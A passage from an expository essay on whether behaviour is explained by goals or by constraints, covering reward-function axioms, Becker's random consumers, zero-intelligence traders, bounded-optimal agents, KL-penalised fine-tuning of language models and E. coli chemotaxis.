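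This explains why adding memory to the state solves the problem for the nursing robot but not for the robot with the hazard limit. The added memory changes what counts as the latest step, so it can fix a violation of the fifth axiom. The limit on average hazard violates Independence and Continuity, which a goal must satisfy to have any utility function over histories, so remembering more of the history does not help.

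A goal can also violate Completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding goals whose values can't be compared or traded off. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that must balance safety against punctuality. If its designer can't decide how many minutes of delay would justify a small extra risk of a crash, the designer has no single reward function to give the taxi.

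Some wishes about an agent concern what it would do in situations that never arise, rather than outcomes. In another example from Abel and colleagues, the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a state that it never reaches. No reward function can rank it above a policy that differs only in that state, because both produce the same history. Bowling and colleagues don't count such wishes as goals, but people do have them. A host may want a guest who *would* leave the last apple, even at a dinner where the basket stays full.

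Anyone who wants to steer an agent with rewards may also need to know which environment it will operate in. Abel and colleagues prove that, for some tasks, a suitable reward function exists in each of several environments but no single one works in all of them. This can't happen to a goal that satisfies the five axioms of Bowling and colleagues, who define goals without reference to the environment, so that the same reward function represents the goal everywhere. The two results are compatible because Abel and colleagues start from a list of acceptable policies. Whether a policy serves a goal depends on what actions do in that environment, so a list that suits one environment may not suit another, even if the designer wants the same thing in both.

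## How limits shape the choices of random traders and agents short of time

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), the economist Gary Becker considered how limits affect people who, unlike the polite guest and the cautious robot, pursue no goal. His households choose at random from whatever they can afford, yet their purchases still obey the law of demand.

### Households that choose at random

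Suppose a household spends its whole income of 100 on tea and coffee, and is equally likely to choose any combination that uses up the money. If tea costs 10 a unit, the household can buy anything from 0 to 10 units, and it buys 5 on average. If tea costs 5, it can buy up to 20 units, and it buys 10 on average. Demand for tea falls as its price rises, although the household isn't maximising anything. Economists call this pattern the law of demand and usually derive it from utility maximisation.

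Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short proof. If the household spends a random share *α* of its income *I* on tea at price *p*, the average number of units it buys is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\bar{\alpha}\, I}{p}$$

where *ᾱ* is the average share. Becker made every share equally likely, so *ᾱ* is one half. Peck points out that any distribution of shares will do, as long as the average lies strictly between 0 and 1. The proof does need the distribution to stay the same when the price changes.

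*The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes Becker's opposite extreme, the "inert" household, which tries to keep choosing what it chose before. Suppose the price of tea rises from 10 to 20, so that the most any household can buy falls from 10 units to 5. Households that bought more than 5 units last week must cut back, and the others buy the same amount as before. If last week's purchases were spread evenly between 0 and 10 units, the average falls from 5 to at most 3.75.

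A utility function fits the random households better on average than individually. Peck notes that their average demand is exactly what a utility maximiser with a Cobb–Douglas function, a common textbook choice, would buy. When the average share is one half, this function can be written as the number of units of tea multiplied by the number of units of coffee. It describes the average purchases and also predicts them at prices that haven't been tried yet.

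But no single household has this function, and one household's choices may not fit any sensible function over tea and coffee. It might buy 8 units of tea and 2 of coffee when both cost 10, although 4 of each would have cost only 80. When tea falls to 5 and coffee rises to 20, it might buy 4 of each, although the first basket would now cost only 80. If more is always better, the first choice means it prefers the 8-and-2 basket, and the second means it prefers the 4-and-4 basket. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments on individual demand that use Becker's random consumer as the rival hypothesis to rational choice.

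An outsider can change what these households buy by changing what they can afford. A tax that raises the price of tea from 10 to 12.50 cuts average purchases from 5 units to 4. An advertising campaign for tea would have no effect on purchases, because the households have no tastes for it to change.

Becker thought his result defended ordinary economics, since economists could go on assuming that households are rational and still get demand right. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) replies that it is odd to keep an assumption because it is superfluous. It also points out that if budgets produce the pattern of demand, market data no longer reveal how well off people are. For example, a household might enjoy only tea but split a budget of 100 at random between tea and another good, when both cost 10 per unit. On average it buys 5 units of each, just as if it valued them equally,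 but it would be much happier with 10 units of tea.

### Where the prices come from

Becker's households respond to prices but take them as given. The economist Israel Kirzner objected in the same year that random and inert buyers can't explain how a market arrives at its prices. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, he thought that reaching those prices requires purposeful people who discover that their plans have failed and make better ones.

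Suppose a hundred random households face a shop with 800 units of tea priced at 10. They buy about 500, leaving about 300 unsold. At 6.25 they would buy all 800, but nothing the households do will lower the price. Somebody has to notice the unsold tea and see a reason to charge less. According to the editors' introduction to the 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), which reprints the exchange, Kirzner also argued that Becker had implicitly assumed people with objectives after all. Liberty Matters' *Austrian versus Chicago Formalism* (2018) quotes his comparison with physics, where nobody would ignore the purposes of molecules if molecules had any.

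Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib, also points out that Becker's argument works only when a cost removes some of the options a person can choose from. He imagines a pedestrian who meets an armed mugger. The pedestrian can open his wallet or keep walking, whether or not the mugger will shoot. A pedestrian who chooses at random therefore walks on just as often as he would without the mugger there. The threat changes his behaviour only if he foresees being shot and wants to avoid it. A budget limits people's choices whatever they believe, but many other costs affect behaviour through people's beliefs and utilities.

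Becker also wrote that households may be irrational while markets are "quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this, because Becker's argument establishes only that demand falls as price rises. It doesn't establish that the market is efficient, with goods going to the people who value them most.

### Traders with zero intelligence

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested the second by replacing the people in a laboratory market with programs that named prices at random. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the programs came out of a course on computer trading that he started after the 1987 stock market crash. His students had written trading strategies and wanted to compete against one of his.

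The market had six buyers and six sellers of an unnamed good. Each seller had a private list of costs, such as 34 dollars to supply a first unit and 46 to supply a second. Each buyer had a private value for each unit. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and a sale occurs whenever a bid and an ask meet. Supply and demand crossed at a price between 82 and 86 dollars, but no trader knew this.

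Three groups traded under the same conditions:

- Human traders, mostly business students, tried to make money.
- Constrained random programs named any price that would not lose them money. A seller drew a number between its cost and 200, and a buyer drew one between 0 and its value. The whole strategy took one line of code, with no memory and no learning.
- Unconstrained random programs drew their prices without regard to cost or value.

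The measure of success was efficiency, the total gain from trade as a share of the largest gain possible. The human traders and the constrained programs both reached about 99 per cent. The unconstrained programs reached between roughly 50 and 90 per cent, depending on the supply and demand they faced. Sunder writes that he and Gode spent months looking for a mistake in their software. They found many bugs, but fixing them didn't change the result.

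A much smaller market shows why the limit matters. Two buyers value a unit at 100 and 60, and two sellers can each supply one unit, at costs of 40 and 80. The largest possible total gain is 60, which requires the first buyer to trade with the first seller and the other two to stay out. Programs that ignore losses will all eventually trade, so their total gain is 160 − 120 = 40, or 67 per cent of the maximum, whoever trades with whom.

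If nobody may trade at a loss, the buyer who values the unit at 60 can never deal with the seller whose cost is 80. Suppose traders meet in random pairs and draw new prices each time, until no profitable trade is left. The best trade, between the buyer who values the unit at 100 and the seller whose cost is 40, happens first in three cases out of four, because the wide gap gives a bid and an ask the most room to cross. In the remaining cases all four traders trade, for a total gain of 40 instead of 60. Expected efficiency is therefore about 92 per cent, even though nobody looks for the best deal.

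The auction's rules also contribute to efficiency. Sunder reports that in a simple model with random traders, the lowest possible expected efficiency is zero if the good goes to buyers at random. It rises to 75 per cent if traders must honour their offers and the best price has priority, and to 81 per cent if sellers as well as buyers can name prices. Letting traders keep drawing new prices also helps. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that when traders cannot redraw, avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency. Learning then raises efficiency sharply, whereas it slightly lowered it when traders could redraw.

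### Whose limit is it?

Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint and credited the market with enforcing it. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real market does this. A market can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have. But the people running it have no reason to stop her from paying $120 for something worth $100 to her, and they couldn't, because they don't know what it is worth to her. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the limit is part of the trader's own rationality, so the experiment shows that markets need traders who decline bad deals.

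This objection seems right, and it changes what the experiment shows about utility functions. To write the one-line strategy, a programmer has to know each trader's costs or values, which are most of what its utility function would contain. But the program uses them only to tell a gain from a loss. It treats gains of 1 and 50 alike, and never passes up the smaller to wait for the larger. In this kind of auction, telling gains from losses is enough to secure nearly all the total gain.

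The constraint isn't enough to settle the price. Gjerstad and Shachat compared how widely prices varied within a trading period. The typical standard deviation was 8.53 for constrained random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a program that used past bids and asks to learn which prices others would accept and then chose the most profitable one. The range of the random programs' prices tends to narrow during a period, as the traders with the most to gain finish trading, but it widens again when the next period begins.

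Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that when supply and demand are asymmetric, even the constrained programs' average price can differ significantly from the theoretical one, by an amount predictable from the probabilities alone. Suppose ten sellers can each supply one unit at a cost of 50, and only five buyers each value a unit at 100. Theory predicts a price of 50, because any seller left without a buyer would undercut the others. Random sellers don't undercut on purpose, so their trades take place at prices scattered between 50 and 100, and the average must be above 50.

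Yet efficiency in this example is 100 per cent, because all five buyers get a unit and each sale creates a gain of 50 whatever the price. The high prices only move part of that gain from buyers to sellers.

The limits explain much about totals and averages, such as how much tea a population buys or how much a market gains from trade, but much less about who chooses what. We can't tell from a budget of 100 which household will buy 9 units of tea and which will buy 1. In the four-trader market, the buyer who values the unit at 60 buys in a quarter of the runs, and only the random draws determine which ones. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer think the results with random traders answer Kirzner, since prices emerged without anybody planning them. The results answer him only roughly, and only for markets with balanced supply and demand. In the lopsided market, the price reaches 50 only if some seller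 wants the sale enough to ask for less.

### An ant on a beach

Random traders have no aim beyond avoiding losses. The ant in Herbert Simon's best-known illustration, from *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), is almost as simple, but it is trying to walk home across a beach. Its track is winding and hard to describe geometrically. The ant only heads roughly for its nest and goes round each obstacle as it meets it, so most of the track's complexity comes from the surface of the beach. Simon suggested that human behaviour is complicated for much the same reason.

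If we know that the ant wants to get home, we can predict where its track will probably end. To predict the turns, we also need a map of the pebbles, because the beach accounts for most of the track's detail. Moving the nest would change where the track ends, while raking the beach would only make the track straighter. What counts as an obstacle also depends on the ant's body, since a crab would walk straight over many of the same pebbles.

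The ant can manage with a crude method because it meets obstacles one at a time. An agent that must choose among many plans before a deadline faces a different limit, because each comparison uses up time.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian ask what an agent short of time ought to do. A perfectly rational agent would maximise expected utility at every instant, but computing the best action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. AI researchers had often settled for programs that would find the right action eventually, such as a chess program that picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

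Another idea is to have the agent work out how much thinking each decision deserves. That calculation also takes time, and is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by evaluating the whole program instead of each decision. They divide an agent into a machine *M* and the program *l* that runs on it. The agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

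where 𝓛_M is the set of programs the machine can run, *E* is the environment, and *V* is the utility of what happens when the machine runs the program there.

One of their examples is an automated mail-sorting facility. In a simpler version, a letter arrives every two seconds, and the machine must send it to a bin before the next one comes. A correctly sorted letter scores 1, and a missed or wrongly sorted one scores 0. A quick program takes one second and is right 70 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.70 a letter. A careful program is right 95 per cent of the time when it finishes, but it takes three seconds, so it always runs out of time and scores 0. The quick program is therefore the better one for this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program takes a second and a half and averages 0.95.

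A faster processor has changed where many letters go, although the utilities are the same. Changing the utilities can also change the best choice. If a wrongly sorted letter scores −3, the quick program averages 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 per letter. On the slow machine, passing every letter to a human clerk is then better, because it scores 0. On the fast machine, the careful program is still best, at 0.80 per letter.

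Limited memory can change behaviour even more sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a fixed number of rounds and can reason without limit, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Cooperation is pointless in the last round, therefore also in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by the mathematician Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. If that number grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists, even though the payoffs are the same.

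The utility function, the machine and the environment together determine which program is best, apart from ties. They determine what the agent will do only if it runs that program. Designers have to find the program and are short of time too, so the program on an actual machine also depends on where they started and how far they searched.

### A default and a price for thinking

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun built the starting point into the theory. In *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information-Processing Costs* (2013), they considered an agent with a default policy, which is what it would do without deliberating. Deliberation moves it away from the default at a cost. If *P*₀(*a*) is the default probability of an action, *U*(*a*) its utility and *T* the price of deliberation, the agent chooses the probabilities *P*(*a*) that maximise

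$$\sum_a P(a)\,U(a) \;-\; T \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{P_0(a)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from its default. It is zero if the agent keeps to the default, and grows as the agent puts more weight on actions that are rare under the default.

At the best set of probabilities, the agent can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means that *U*(*a*) − *T* log(*P*(*a*)/*P*₀(*a*)) must be the same for every action. Solving for *P*(*a*) gives

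$$P(a) = \frac{P_0(a)\, e^{U(a)/T}}{\sum_b P_0(b)\, e^{U(b)/T}}$$

so the probability of an action is proportional to its default probability times exp(*U*/*T*).

Suppose a manager has three ways to answer a complaint. She can send the standard letter, telephone the customer, or investigate. Their default probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their utilities are 0, 1 and 2. The rule gives the following:

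| Price of deliberation | Standard letter | Telephone | Investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large *T* | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| *T* = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| *T* = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| *T* close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For *T* = 1, for example, the three products are 0.90 × 1 = 0.90, 0.09 × 2.72 = 0.245 and 0.01 × 7.39 = 0.074. They add up to 1.219, and dividing each product by this total gives the probabilities in the table.

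When deliberation uses up a great deal of utility, the manager keeps to her default and her utilities make no difference. Becker's households behave like this, with a default that spreads probability evenly over the baskets they can just afford. When deliberation uses up almost no utility, she maximises utility. In between, both her default and her utilities affect her choice. At *T* = 1 she will usually send the letter, the worst of her options, but she is not making a mistake. If she always investigated, she would gain a utility of 2 but lose 4.61 to deliberation, a net loss of 2.61. The mixture in the table gives her a net gain of 0.20, compared with 0.11 if she never deliberates.

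The difficulty of deliberation (*T*) also determines how much an outsider can influence her by changing her utilities. If her employer raises the utility of investigating from 2 to 3, the probability that she investigates rises from 84 per cent to more than 99 per cent at *T* = 0.25, from 6 to 15 per cent at *T* = 1, and only from 1.6 to 2.0 per cent at *T* = 4. If the default probability of investigating were exactly zero, as calling a taxi is for the commuter who never thinks of it, no bonus would have any effect, however easy deliberation was.

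The weakest part of the theory is its measure of the effort of deciding. This measure depends only on how far the probabilities move, so any two changes of the same size count as equal effort. In chess, however, one surprising move may be easy to find and another may take an hour of analysis, even if a player's habits made both equally unlikely. The formula is exact for agents whose effort follows this measure, but it is an idealisation for a person under time pressure.

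### The same rule in fine-tuning

Engineers impose that penalty themselves on many language models. A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. After training it on a large body of text, developers often fine-tune it by rewarding its replies, for instance with scores from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. If they trained for reward alone, the model could drift into strange text that scores well. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before fine-tuning.

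The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by a coefficient *β*. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the policy that maximises reward minus this penalty. For a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, it is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *π*_ref is the starting model, *r* is the reward, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Ortega and Braun's rule. The starting model is the default policy, the reward takes the place of utility, and *β* is the price *T*.

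If a starting model gives three replies with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, then the ideal fine-tuned model at *β* = 1 gives them with probabilities 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06, like the manager. The reply with the lowest reward is still the most likely. If one reply starts out a million times less likely than another, its reward must be 13.8*β* higher for the two to become equally likely. Two developers who use the same reward and the same *β* on different starting models should expect different behaviour.

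The formula describes the best possible result of this training, and a real training run stops short of it. Some developers also leave out the penalty, as ByteDance and its partners did for DAPO (2025), a system for training models to reason. The starting model still has an influence then, because this training rewards replies the model itself produces, and a reply it never produces can't earn a reward directly.

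*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula in reverse. Given a starting model and a fine-tuned one, we can calculate a reward for which the fine-tuned model is the ideal result. This reward is *β* times the logarithm of the fine-tuned model's probability divided by the starting model's, plus a constant for each prompt. So we can describe what fine-tuning did with a reward function, but the function changes if we measure from a different starting model.

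### Folding the default into the utility function

A defender of utility functions can reply that the default is just another part of what the agent wants. The algebra supports this. Define a new function

$$V(a) = U(a) + T \log P_0(a)$$

and the rule becomes *P*(*a*) proportional to exp(*V*(*a*)/*T*), with no default in it. For the manager at *T* = 1, the new utilities are −0.11 for the standard letter, −1.41 for telephoning and −2.61 for investigating. On this description she likes sending the standard letter, and chooses with some random error.

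As long as the default and the penalty on deliberation stay fixed, we can't tell from her choices which description is right. Both make the same predictions even if one of the three options becomes unavailable, because the other two keep the same relative probabilities under each description.

The two descriptions make different predictions if a quiet month gives her more time and lowers *T* from 1 to 0.25. The original description predicts that she will investigate 84 per cent of complaints. If we keep the new utilities and lower *T*, she should make fewer errors in pursuing what she likes, so she should send the standard letter more than 99 per cent of the time. The new function fits everything she did in the busy month, but for the quiet month it predicts the opposite of what an agent following Ortega and Braun's rule would do.

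The defender can repair this by recalculating *V* for the new *T*, which gives values of −0.03, 0.40 and 0.85 and puts investigating now at the top. But she can do that only if she knows the original utilities, the default and *T* separately. The repaired function summarizes all three and changes whenever one of them does. Similarly, somebody could write down the function that fits the twitching robot only after finding out what the robot would do.

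The distinction also matters to anyone who wants to change the agent. At *T* = 1, adding 1 to the utility of investigating has the same effect as multiplying the default odds of investigating by 2.72. Either change adds 1 to *V*. If *T* then falls to 0.25, the added utility multiplies the odds of investigating by about 55, while the changed default still multiplies them by only 2.72.

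## How a bacterium steers without a stored goal

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no utilities to change, unlike the manager who answers complaints, whose employer can change hers with a bonus. It is a single cell about two thousandths of a millimetre long, with no nervous system, yet it reliably finds its way to food. Biologists know in great detail how it does this, so it is a good case for studying what produces directed behaviour without a stored goal.

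### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella. *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis* explains that the flagella form a bundle when they turn anticlockwise, and the bundle drives the cell forward in a "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle tends to separate and the cell "tumbles", which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction. A run lasts about a second on average, and *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli* puts a tumble at about 0.15 seconds.

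The cell can't aim, but it gets to food by tumbling less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, a behaviour called chemotaxis. Suppose a cell in a narrow tube swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs average 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. One average run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back. Including 0.3 seconds for two tumbles, it gains 10 micrometres every 2.8 seconds, or about 13 millimetres an hour.

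To do this, the cell has to detect whether the concentration is rising. It is too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably, so it compares the present concentration with that of the recent past. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this in 1972 by suddenly mixing bacteria into a solution with a higher, uniform concentration of attractant. The cells stopped tumbling for a while, even though there was no gradient to climb. Later experiments with brief pulses of attractant showed that the cell in effect compares the concentration over the last second with that over about three seconds before it.

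A few proteins make the comparison. Receptors on the cell's surface bind the attractant. An enzyme attached to them, CheA, puts phosphate groups on a small protein called CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Attractant on the receptors makes CheA less active, so the cell tumbles less. Over the next few seconds, another enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. When CheA is too active, the enzyme CheB removes methyl groups. This resetting is called adaptation. The number of methyl groups lags behind the concentration, so it serves as a short memory.

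After adapting, a cell in a rich solution tumbles about as often as one in a poor solution, so its tumbling rate doesn't measure how good a place is. No part of the cell lists the places it could go or ranks them. The number of methyl groups is a record of where the cell has been rather than a score, and the cell does nothing to maximise it.

The attractant doesn't have to be food either. *E. coli* gathers where there is plenty of α-methylaspartate, a chemical it can't digest.

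A bacterium can even have a preferred value without storing it as a number. *Behaviors and Strategies of Bacterial Navigation in Chemical and Nonchemical Gradients* (Hu and Tu, 2014) discusses how the same signalling machinery takes *E. coli* to an intermediate acidity or temperature from either side. For acidity, two kinds of receptor have opposite effects on tumbling, and the cell settles where they balance. If the cell makes more of one kind, the balance point moves.

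Genetically identical cells raised in the same conditions also differ a good deal in how often they tumble. A cell whose motors turn clockwise 90 per cent of the time tumbles almost twice a second and hardly goes anywhere. These differences may be useful. Vladimirov, Løvdok and colleagues (2008), in *Dependence of Bacterial Chemotaxis on Gradient Shape and Adaptation Rate*, simulated populations and suggested that in a mixture of fast and slow adapters, some cells would be well suited to each kind of gradient.

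### Constraints that maintain one another

If no goal produces this behaviour, perhaps the whole physical organisation of the cell does. No author defends this view in full, but several supply parts of it.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, use "constraint" in a narrower sense than we have so far. For them, a structure constrains a process if it changes how the process goes and the features that make the difference stay the same throughout the process. An enzyme is a constraint because it speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, but the sugar that a cell burns is not a constraint on the burning, because the burning destroys it.

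Whether something is a constraint depends on the timescale. Over a tenth of a second, the number of methyl groups on the receptors is a constraint because it hardly changes and it affects how active CheA is. Over ten seconds, that number is the product of another process, which CheR and CheB constrain.

One constraint depends on another if the second constrains a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on another member, each has another member that depends on it, and the set can't be split into two closed sets. Montévil and Mossio call this "closure". Many natural cycles lack it. In the water cycle, for example, clouds become rain and rain becomes rivers, but none of them constrains the others. The constraints, such as the shape of the ground, come from outside the cycle.

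In *E. coli*, the ribosomes and the strands of messenger RNA they translate are constraints on the production of proteins. These proteins include the enzymes that extract energy from food and the pumps and channels that control what crosses the membrane. Without these proteins the cell could not make new ribosomes, so the constraints maintain one another. The ribosomes also make the receptors, the Che proteins and the proteins for the flagellar motors.

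All the parts of the steering system therefore depend on the ribosomes. They belong to the closed set only if some other constraint also depends on them. That is so when food is scarce, because a cell that can't reach food soon can't replace its ribosomes. But in a shaken flask of rich broth, mutants without flagella grow well. By the definition, the steering system is then outside the closure, even though it works exactly as before. Montévil and Mossio can accept this, since they say that closure always holds relative to particular outside conditions. But it means we can predict little about what a part will do next from knowing whether it belongs to the closed organisation.

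Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological*, use closure to explain how an organism can have a goal that no designer gave it. The activities of a closed organisation help to maintain the conditions that make those activities possible. They argue that the goal of these activities is therefore the organisation's own existence. Such a goal is a property of the whole organisation, so no part of the cell needs to contain it.

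In *Biological Organization*, Bich gives regulation as much weight as self-maintenance, because an organisation could maintain itself while doing the same thing all the time. Through regulation, an organism changes its activities to suit its own state and its surroundings. The bacterium *Synechococcus* photosynthesises by day and fixes nitrogen at night, because the oxygen from photosynthesis would inactivate the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. Chemotaxis is also a form of regulation, but it works over seconds rather than hours.

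In the strongest form of the constraint view, a cell's behaviour follows from all its constraints, how they depend on one another, and its surroundings. On this view, "looking for food" is our description of the result, and someone who knew all the constraints would have no use for a utility function.

### Context as a cause

The philosopher Alicia Juarrero goes further and argues that such a network is a cause in its own right. She distinguishes three roles for constraints, which metronomes can illustrate. Metronomes on a solid floor each keep their own time, but on a shelf that can wobble, the swing of each one slightly affects the others. The shelf is an *enabling* constraint because it makes the metronomes depend on one another. After a while they tick together, and the relation between their swings becomes a *constitutive* constraint because it makes them a synchronised group. The common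 rhythm is also a *governing* constraint because it brings a metronome back into step if someone nudges it.

The flagella of *E. coli* behave similarly. As they turn in the same fluid, they wrap into a bundle, which then keeps each filament turning with the rest.

When Juarrero says that context acts as a cause, she means that it changes what the parts can do or are likely to do. It doesn't supply the energy, as a billiard ball does when it sets another moving. The springs supply the energy for every tick of the metronomes, but they don't explain why the ticks coincide.

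Montévil and Mossio agree that a constraint can have effects without supplying energy. They describe constraints as mostly limiting, whereas Juarrero calls the constraints in living things generative, meaning that they make new behaviour possible. Montévil and Mossio think both descriptions are right at different timescales. Without its enzyme, a reaction might take centuries. Over that time the enzyme only speeds up something that was possible anyway, but within the life of a cell the reaction wouldn't happen without it.

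A sceptic can reply that the shelf affects each metronome through ordinary pushes, so a description of all the pushes explains the motion without any mention of context. *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (Ellis, 2020) argues that the laws for the parts don't determine the outcome by themselves, because it also depends on constraints that the larger structure sets. In the bacterium, physics governs every CheY molecule, but how many of them carry phosphate depends on the state of the receptors. The sceptic will point out that the receptors are made of molecules too. I don't think we need to settle this to predict what the cell will do, because both sides need to know how the parts are arranged, and they can't work that out from a goal.

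### From self-maintenance to agency

A cell might maintain itself without being an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, complain that biologists and philosophers often run several different conditions together, and propose to separate four:

- Autonomy: the system rebuilds the constraints it needs in order to continue, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
- Goal-directedness: its organisation makes it tend towards conditions in which it can survive, including after a disturbance.
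- Agency: it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of what may happen, using an internal structure that it produces and maintains itself.
- Open-endedness: it can change what it is able to sense and do, and so what matters to it.

A thermostat also returns a room to a set temperature, but someone else chose that temperature and built its sensor. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore don't count it as an agent.

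They propose six measurements and stress that no single one is enough. Three of them bear most directly on agency:

- The semantic closure index concerns "interpreters", the parts that turn a signal into a consequence. It is the share of a system's interpreters that the system maintains for itself and that make a difference when disturbed, weighted by how much its survival depends on each. If three interpreters have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an experimenter has to supply the last one, the index is 5/6.
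- Measurement–control complementarity is higher when what the system senses now helps to predict what it does a moment later, and what it does now helps to predict what it senses later.
- Anticipatory modulation tests whether some internal variable improves our predictions, and whether disrupting that variable does more harm to the system's adaptive behaviour than equally severe damage elsewhere.

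The other three measure how often the system gains new ways of sensing and acting, whether it keeps producing novelty that no fixed description covers, and how efficiently it learns while staying alive.

López-Díaz and Gershenson use the slime mould *Physarum* as their single-celled example and do not score *E. coli*. The slime mould's movements seem to depend on rhythmic changes in calcium. They suggest disrupting these rhythms while leaving the chemical gradients in place. If the slime mould then stops adapting to its surroundings, this would be evidence that its internal state guides it.

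Whether *E. coli* anticipates its future would depend on which formula for anticipation we use. The obvious internal variable is the number of methyl groups on its receptors. One formula measures how much this number helps us predict the cell's next action when we already know its surroundings and history. It would hardly help, because the number is itself a record of the concentrations the cell has passed through, so by this formula the cell merely reacts to its past. Another formula measures how much the number helps us predict how well the cell will fare when we know only the present conditions. Here it should help, and the cell would count as anticipating, because having few methyl groups for the present concentration means that the concentration has been rising, so the cell is probably heading for food.

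Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, considers every organism an agent, including a bacterium swimming up a nutrient gradient, and accepts that its "predictive models" may be simple evolved mechanisms. He argues that an algorithm's goals always come from someone outside it, whereas nobody gave the bacterium its goal of staying alive. But this argument about where goals come from doesn't show that we can predict what a bacterium will do from that goal. A cell that swims towards a chemical it can't digest, for example, is doing nothing for its survival.

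### What an optimisation principle can predict

The cell contains no utility function, but a biologist can write one down, work out which response would score best, and compare it with the response measured in experiments.

*The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State* takes this approach with two standards of success: how well cells climb a gradient at first, and how closely they gather around the peak in the long run. A response that is best by one standard is poor by the other, but one that optimises a combination of the two closely resembles the measured response. This is good evidence for such a compromise, though the modeller had some freedom in choosing what to combine.

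In *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response*, Celani and Vergassola (2010) look for the response that gives the cell the highest guaranteed uptake of attractant, whatever pattern of concentrations it meets. This "maximin" response matches the one that experimenters have measured.

Suppose response A collects 10 units of food where gradients are steady but only 2 where patches of food keep shifting, while response B collects 6 and 5 respectively. Maximin selects B, because its worst result is 5 and A's is 2. An expected utility maximiser would choose A if it thought the chance of steady gradients was above three in seven. So Celani and Vergassola's principle scores outcomes, as a utility function does, but applying it requires only a list of possible environments, not their probabilities.

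Their result shows that a utility-like description can predict an organism's behaviour without the organism storing it. Natural selection may have produced the response over many generations, as cells that fed well in changeable surroundings left more descendants. Someone who knew nothing about CheA or methyl groups could still have worked out roughly how the cell weighs the recent past.

However, they could not have done so from the score alone. A cell that could see the food and swim straight to it would score higher than any real bacterium. The problem is interesting only because *E. coli* can't choose its direction, senses only the few molecules that reach its receptors, and gets knocked off course by the surrounding water within about ten seconds, which makes older information useless. *Adaptation and Optimal Chemotactic Strategy for E. Coli* also derives an optimal strategy, and takes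 most of its constraints from experiments on how the cell moves and senses.

How well a strategy works also depends on the environment. In *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017) simulated several strategies in changing surroundings. In one, the "speculator", the cell compares the present concentration with the long-term average. It keeps tumbling, and so stays in place, if the present concentration is better, and swims away otherwise. Where food is patchy but changes slowly, this does as well as *E. coli*'s strategy. It also explains experiments on another bacterium, *Rhodobacter sphaeroides*. *E. coli* instead tumbles less as conditions improve, so two species can both be good at finding food while doing opposite things in a good spot.

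### Making the constraint view testable

If "the whole organisation" includes everything in the cell and its surroundings, nothing could count against the claim that it determines behaviour. If *E. coli* swam away from food, we would say that its organisation determined that too. The claim also doesn't help anyone who wants to change what the cell does. A utility function that gives every outcome the same score is also compatible with any behaviour.

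Closure is more specific, but some cases are hard to classify. Mossio and Bich thought it highly unlikely outside biology, but Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life as Plasmas* that a dusty plasma, which is lifeless, has it. A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with tiny grains floating in it, and the grains can form spiral strings. The strings channel the flow of the gas, and the flow holds the strings together, so they fall apart if it stops.

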